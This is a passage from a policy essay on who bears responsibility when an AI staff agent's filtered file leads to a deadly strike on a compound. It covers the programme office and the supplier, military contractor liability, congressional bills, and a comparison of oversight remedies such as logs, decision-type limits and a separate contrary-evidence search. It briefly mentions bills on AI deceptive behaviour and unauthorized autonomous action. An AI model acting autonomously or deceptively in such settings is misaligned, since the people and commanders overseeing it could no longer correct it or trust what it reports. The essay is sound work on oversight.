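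#### The programme office

The office that bought and configured the agent had the most control over whether anyone would see the patrol's report. It decided that the summary would show only supporting sources, accepted the tests and allowed the agent to keep notes on which units were unreliable. If its testers had noticed the agent dropping reports with unusual spellings, and a manager had accepted the fault to meet a deadline, that manager would deserve more blame than the operator.

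O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote the scholar Kevin Baker, who made a similar point about Minab. He wrote that after some people failed to update a database, "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

Criminal law seldom reaches such people. Several officials may have shared the decision, some may have moved to other jobs, and none ordered the attack. They are more likely to face an internal inquiry, questions from Congress or a bad performance review. If the office had classified the agent as outside Directive 3000.09, it would not have needed the senior signatures that could have helped investigators trace the decision.

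#### The supplier

The supplier knew how its model had performed in its own tests but may not have known which reports the headquarters used or what the agent had stored in memory. If the agent ran on a classified network, the supplier might learn of the strike from the news. It also has limited control after delivery. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason to want this, but it then takes on more responsibility for leaving a faulty agent in service.

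The Pentagon could seek a remedy under the contract, and a supplier that lied about its test results could face fraud charges. The victims' families would find it much harder to sue. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known faults. The vague requirements GAO found in Maven's early contracts could weaken this defence.

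A bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4656, covers model events including deceptive behaviour and "unauthorized autonomous action". Timely warnings about such events would help, but they might not have prevented this strike, because the agent ranked one report too low without breaking any rule or deliberately deceiving anyone.

The investigation could easily end with a reprimand for the operator and no criminal charge against anyone. That can happen without AI. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members and brought no criminal charges. An agent makes that outcome more likely if it replaces the person who would have known about the missing report.

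### Remedies

The compound case gives a rough test of five common proposals.

| Remedy | Effect in the compound case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Investigators know who was responsible for the agent and its data | An owner with no power to stop the agent only takes the blame |
| Logs of discarded options and reports | Investigators find the patrol's report, and the commander might have found it in time | The agent discarded 596 reports, too many to read |
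| Limits by type of decision | An analyst must search recent reports before any strike on a building in a town | Someone has to classify each case correctly |
| Minimum review time | Probably little, because the report was not in the file | Time can pass without anyone checking |
| Exclusion from lethal decisions | A human analyst assembles the file | The work takes longer, and the analyst may also miss the report |

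**Minimum review time** is the weakest of these when used alone. The commander would not have learned about the families from ten more minutes with the same page. The rule would help if it required him to spend that time looking for contrary evidence and allowed exceptions for urgent threats such as an incoming missile.

Naming the people responsible for an agent is easy and useful, but it matters who they are. Senate bill S.4697 in the U.S. Congress defines a "designated commander" for an autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking officer who exercises command authority over it. That officer can demand changes but may be several levels away from the people who use the weapon. For a staff agent, it would be better to name one person for its data, another for its configuration and updates, and a third for each decision that relies on it. Each would need the authority to stop the part they are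 responsible for.

Logs would have made the biggest difference to the investigation, but to prevent the strike they would also have had to direct someone to the right report. A headquarters could give a separate search program the opposite task of finding any evidence that civilians use the compound. This program should use a different model and have no access to the first agent's memory, which would make it less likely to repeat the mistake. An analyst could then read five or ten contrary reports instead of 596. For plans that do not involve a strike, the log should also include rejected options, such as the ford in the river-crossing example.

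Setting an agent's limits by type of decision is the best way to use scarce reviewers. The Pentagon already applies this idea to weapons. Directive 3000.09 waives senior review for some supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against incoming attacks, if they engage only equipment, not people. A command could let an agent order spare parts on its own, require an officer to approve a convoy route, and insist on a separate human search before a strike in a populated area. The categories need to be based on possible harm, because an agent that drafts a document may do more damage than one that issues a minor order.

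It is hard to define which tasks a ban on agents in all lethal decisions would cover. Some people would apply it only to the order to fire, but a ban that narrow would have changed nothing at the compound. Others would include the choice of evidence, as Davidovic's argument suggests, and perhaps the fuel estimate that determines which attack is possible. A practical rule could prohibit commanders from relying solely on an agent's file when they approve a strike that may kill civilians.

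Nuclear weapons justify a stricter exclusion because one mistake could be catastrophic. The Senate bill would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate one. According to Liang, it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. An agent could also produce the warnings and assessments that lead to a launch decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks includes integrating nuclear command and control. An effective exclusion would therefore have to cover the information that reaches leaders as well as the launch order.

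Other countries would also want evidence that the United States was complying. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Inspectors do not yet have a comparable instrument for detecting whether an agent helped write a leader's briefing.
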